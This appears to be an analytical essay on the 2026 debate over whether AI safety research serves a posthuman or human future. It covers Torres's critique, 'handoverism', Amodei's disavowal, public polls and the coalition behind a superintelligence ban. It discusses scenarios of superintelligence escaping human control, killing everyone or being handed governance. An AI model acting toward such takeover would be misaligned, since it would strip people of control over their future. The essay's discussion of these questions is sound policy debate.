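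Some invented numbers show why the two camps value alignment research differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence escapes control and kills everyone. If it stays under control, there is a 30% chance that posthumans eventually replace ordinary humans. The chance that *Homo sapiens* disappears is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37%.

If researchers halved the risk of losing control from 10% to 5%, the total risk would fall only from 37% to 33.5% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30), because humans would still be replaced in some of the cases where control was kept. If the chance of replacement in those cases is raised from 30% to 95%, to reflect Torres's doubts about coexistence, the same halving lowers the total from 95.5% to 95.25%.

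By that measure, alignment research hardly helps the species. But it would still save billions of people from being killed, and Torres, as an equivalence theorist, should care a great deal about how a species ends. Alignment could also serve the critics directly, since people who wanted to remain human could use an obedient superintelligence to cure diseases and police a treaty against uploading. Whether alignment brings a posthuman future closer therefore depends on whose wishes the superintelligence follows.

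### Torres on the purpose of AI safety

In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argues that the field's ultimate aims, "as traditionally conceived", are broadly pro-extinctionist.

Torres's argument begins with the history of the term "existential risk". In this account, early transhumanists wanted genetic engineering, nanotechnology and superintelligence because these would allow them to become posthuman and fill the universe with digital people. They then realised that the same technologies could kill everyone. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up whole fields of research, but that would have meant giving up utopia too. Bostrom introduced the term two years later. Torres takes it to cover anything that would prevent a cosmic civilisation of digital posthumans, including a decision never to build the technology. Yudkowsky and others founded the field of AI safety to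 deal with the greatest of these risks. Torres concludes that, in the field's original sense, an "aligned" superintelligence is one that delivers the utopia and a "misaligned" one is any that doesn't.

Torres has good evidence about the founders. Yudkowsky has written of a "glorious transhumanist future", and his institute still said in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. Torres also belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, and so knows it firsthand.

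But the definition of alignment doesn't follow from the field's history. Bostrom's 2002 account concerned the destruction of intelligent life or the permanent loss of its potential. A superintelligence that cured cancer and then did nothing more would not be a catastrophe on that account, because it wouldn't have destroyed anything or closed off the future. It wouldn't have delivered utopia either, but few researchers would call it misaligned. A field can also move away from its founders' aims, and an engineer who stops a chatbot from lying to customers is working on alignment in the ordinary sense even if she has never heard of posthumans.

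Many people who work on AI safety now say openly that they want humans to remain in charge. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed the idea of handing the future to AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to use monitoring and aligned AIs to keep misaligned AIs too weak to endanger the world. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, goes further. In terms close to Torres's, his *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attacks utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

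These examples show that not everyone in AI safety is working towards replacement. But they answer only part of the criticism, because humans could stay in control throughout the transformation that Torres thinks most of the movement hopes for. If humans chose to upload everyone, a researcher who cared only about human control would have no reason to object. To separate themselves fully from the project Torres describes, safety researchers would also have to say whether they count uploads as human.

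### How many people want a handover

In the autumn of 2026 the debate shifted from extinction to who should hold power. Handing power to AI could leave every human alive and comfortable, so it need not be succession. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* that Scott Alexander distinguishes the two by whose interests come first. Successionists would let AI rule even at the expense of human interests, and Alexander says almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Supporters of a handover put human interests first but think aligned AIs might serve them better than human rulers would, which Alexander finds plausible. In the most extreme of the five arrangements he describes, people satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

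Teslo answers that even this happy version looks closer to a dystopia. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, how most of humanity would have consented to it, or how people would remain useful to one another. She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent enough to trust. Alexander's argument therefore depends mostly on his condition that people be satisfied first, because people who were wrong about it could not undo their mistake.

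People have repeated Teslo's estimate of the idea's support more widely than her objections. Parekh reports it as 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. The estimate appears to rest on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco rather than on a survey. The people she met may not be typical of researchers in London or Beijing, or of quieter researchers in San Francisco.

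It is also unclear what the people in that 30% to 40% believe. Parekh counts anyone who holds "some version" of the view that humanity will, or should, hand control to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats the estimate but defines the view as the belief that humanity *should* do so. The AI company employee in Teslo's essay, who expected to live under an AI's rule and would have preferred something else, fits only Parekh's wider definition.

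Dean Ball, who thinks the view is extremely common, also distinguishes expecting AI rule from wanting it. He told a Harvard audience that this "silent consensus", as he calls it, exists only because people feel AI rule is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball works for OpenAI, which gains if the public associates the idea with a competitor, although he says in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that he is speaking for himself. Teslo's number is best treated as an informed guess until somebody asks a proper sample of researchers separately what they expect and what they want.

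### Amodei's disavowal

The competitor is Anthropic. On 25 November 2026 Mills reported that a common view inside the company was that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also mentioned an old slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

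Amodei replied in a post the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the post, in which he wrote that AI should be subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared handing power to AI with accepting an autocrat because autocrats decide quickly. He also accused rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building the same products. Axios stood by its story.

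Much of the evidence against Amodei is about letting AI do particular tasks rather than letting it govern. Mills quotes him as saying that we really want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." If he means something like letting software drive a car because it crashes less often, he is giving up no more free will than a train passenger does. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

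A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is more awkward. It suggests that in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Distributing resources this way is a power of government, but he offered this as a possibility and said that the AIs' judgements could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject. According to Castro, he pointed instead to the essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight.

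Williams doesn't believe the denial, arguing that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One of them may be Tom Brown, a co-founder, whom Parekh lists as expecting a "handoff". Brown's expectation is poor evidence of what Amodei wants, though it is relevant to predicting what the company will do. Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely and often criticises Anthropic, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. He doubts that the slide, from a 2023 presentation, went through full corporate approval.

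Both could be partly right, because a person can sincerely reject a handover and still help to cause one. Mowshowitz argues that the companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan for what happens after they build superintelligence. The only real alternative he can find is not to build it. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, similarly complains that nobody voted to have machines replace people, and argues that a truly democratic approach is therefore incompatible with Amodei's own business. Amodei's private beliefs matter less than whether his company's products would leave voters with anything to decide.

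The same question applies to OpenAI. Sam Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". It also says that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative. The statement doesn't mention that companies could satisfy a relative limit by making people more capable. Altman's old hope of merging with machines would fit within such a limit, so an anti-transhumanist would gain nothing from it.

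### What the polls asked

Ordinary people seem to like a handover much less than people in the AI industry do. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a survey in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans, selected to represent the adult population, about futures that AI companies describe as success.

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
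| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

This is much better evidence than an estimate from conversations, and it supports Torres's suspicion that most people don't want AI to take over. Teslo also concludes that, since Anthropic's own head of alignment puts the chance of extinction above 10%, the industry is asking people to risk their lives for a future they don't want.

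The answers are better evidence of attitudes to machines in government than of attitudes to posthumans, because someone who wants humans to make all major decisions might or might not consider an uploaded politician human. The questions also don't cover whether people would accept more AI in exchange for a cure for ageing, the benefit that matters most to Bostrom. Teslo herself limits her conclusion to the social and economic side of the promised utopia.

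Other polls also show broad support for controlling AI, but not for stopping its development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% said that AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but people could give that answer because they worry about superintelligence or because automated customer service annoys them. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% who would push the button. People may answer differently when a poll lets them choose between slowing AI and stopping it. Most Americans want more caution, but these polls don't establish that most want a permanent ban.

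### Allies against superintelligence

The two camps often agree on the immediate question of whether to build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark helped to found, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, both signed it. Signatories from outside AI research included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI. The concerns listed in the statement's introduction include extinction and the loss of freedom and dignity, so people could sign it for quite different reasons.

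The alliance was visible again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, the essayist Solnit (2026) presented his warning as part of a conflict between human beings and people who worship machines. Torres was more suspicious, and saw an apparently coordinated effort by people in the TESCREAL movement to publicise the resignation. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres complains that journalists give members of that movement a platform without explaining the worldview they share, and names Coxon, Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo as examples.

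This helps readers understand what these campaigners would do with a safe superintelligence, but it isn't a reason to reject their warnings, which could be correct whatever future they hope for. Torres also wants the race to stop. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent, and many of the campaigners would agree.

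Tegmark has proposed dividing the AI safety community by policy, into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls this framing counterproductive. Tegmark's division does predict who will support a ban today, but it hides the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Torres about what a ban is for by putting them on the same side.

### If alignment were solved

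That disagreement would begin to matter before a ban ended. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) suggests that people could use a global pause, which Alexander hopes would last for decades, to study alignment, find ways to increase human intelligence, or strengthen the pause so that it could continue indefinitely. Increasing human intelligence appeals to people who fear losing control, because more intelligent humans might be better at solving alignment. Fukuyama would see this as the beginning of the end of human equality. Opponents of a posthuman future could end up defending a pause that its other supporters were using to produce the first posthumans.

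If researchers solved alignment and could prove it, they would meet the *Statement on Superintelligence*'s requirement for scientific consensus, and Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main reason for a ban. Torres would still insist on the public's consent, which the statement also requires. Even if the public agreed, Kass and the Vatican would still object, because their objections don't depend on safety or public consent.

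Some people in AI safety have the opposite worry, that a pause might never end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this risk is low. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If the technology is as good as its supporters believe, she writes, people probably won't forget about it. Her argument should reassure anyone who wants superintelligence eventually, but it also implies that a ban would only postpone what Rubin and Kingsnorth oppose.
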